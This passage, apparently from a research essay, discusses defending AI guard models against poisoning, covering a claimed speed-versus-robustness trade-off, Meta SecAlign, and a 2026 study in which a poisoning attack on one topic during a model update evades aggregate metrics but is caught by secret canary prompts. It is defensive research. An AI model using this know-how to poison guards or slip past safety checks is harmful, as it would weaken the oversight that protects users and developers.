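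Huang and colleagues conclude that a response system cannot be fast, generalise well and resist poisoning all at once. Their experiments don't prove this, and the result with Meta SecAlign suggests that these goals conflict less than they conclude, at least against a simple attacker. In practice, defenders often have to choose between responding quickly and checking reports first. A person could read 18 suspicious reports in an afternoon, but that would delay each response by an afternoon, and a large service may receive thousands of reports.

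Testing the updated guard before release catches some poisoning, but only if the tests cover the affected topic. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes an attack on one topic during a model update. In all 30 cases, the guard's overall false-positive rate stayed within a factor of 1.5 of the rate after a clean update, and its overall ranking score barely fell, so a developer who checked only the averages would have missed the attack. A small set of secret test prompts on the affected topic, known as canaries, revealed the attack in every case in one setting. Canaries work only while the attacker doesn't know what they are.
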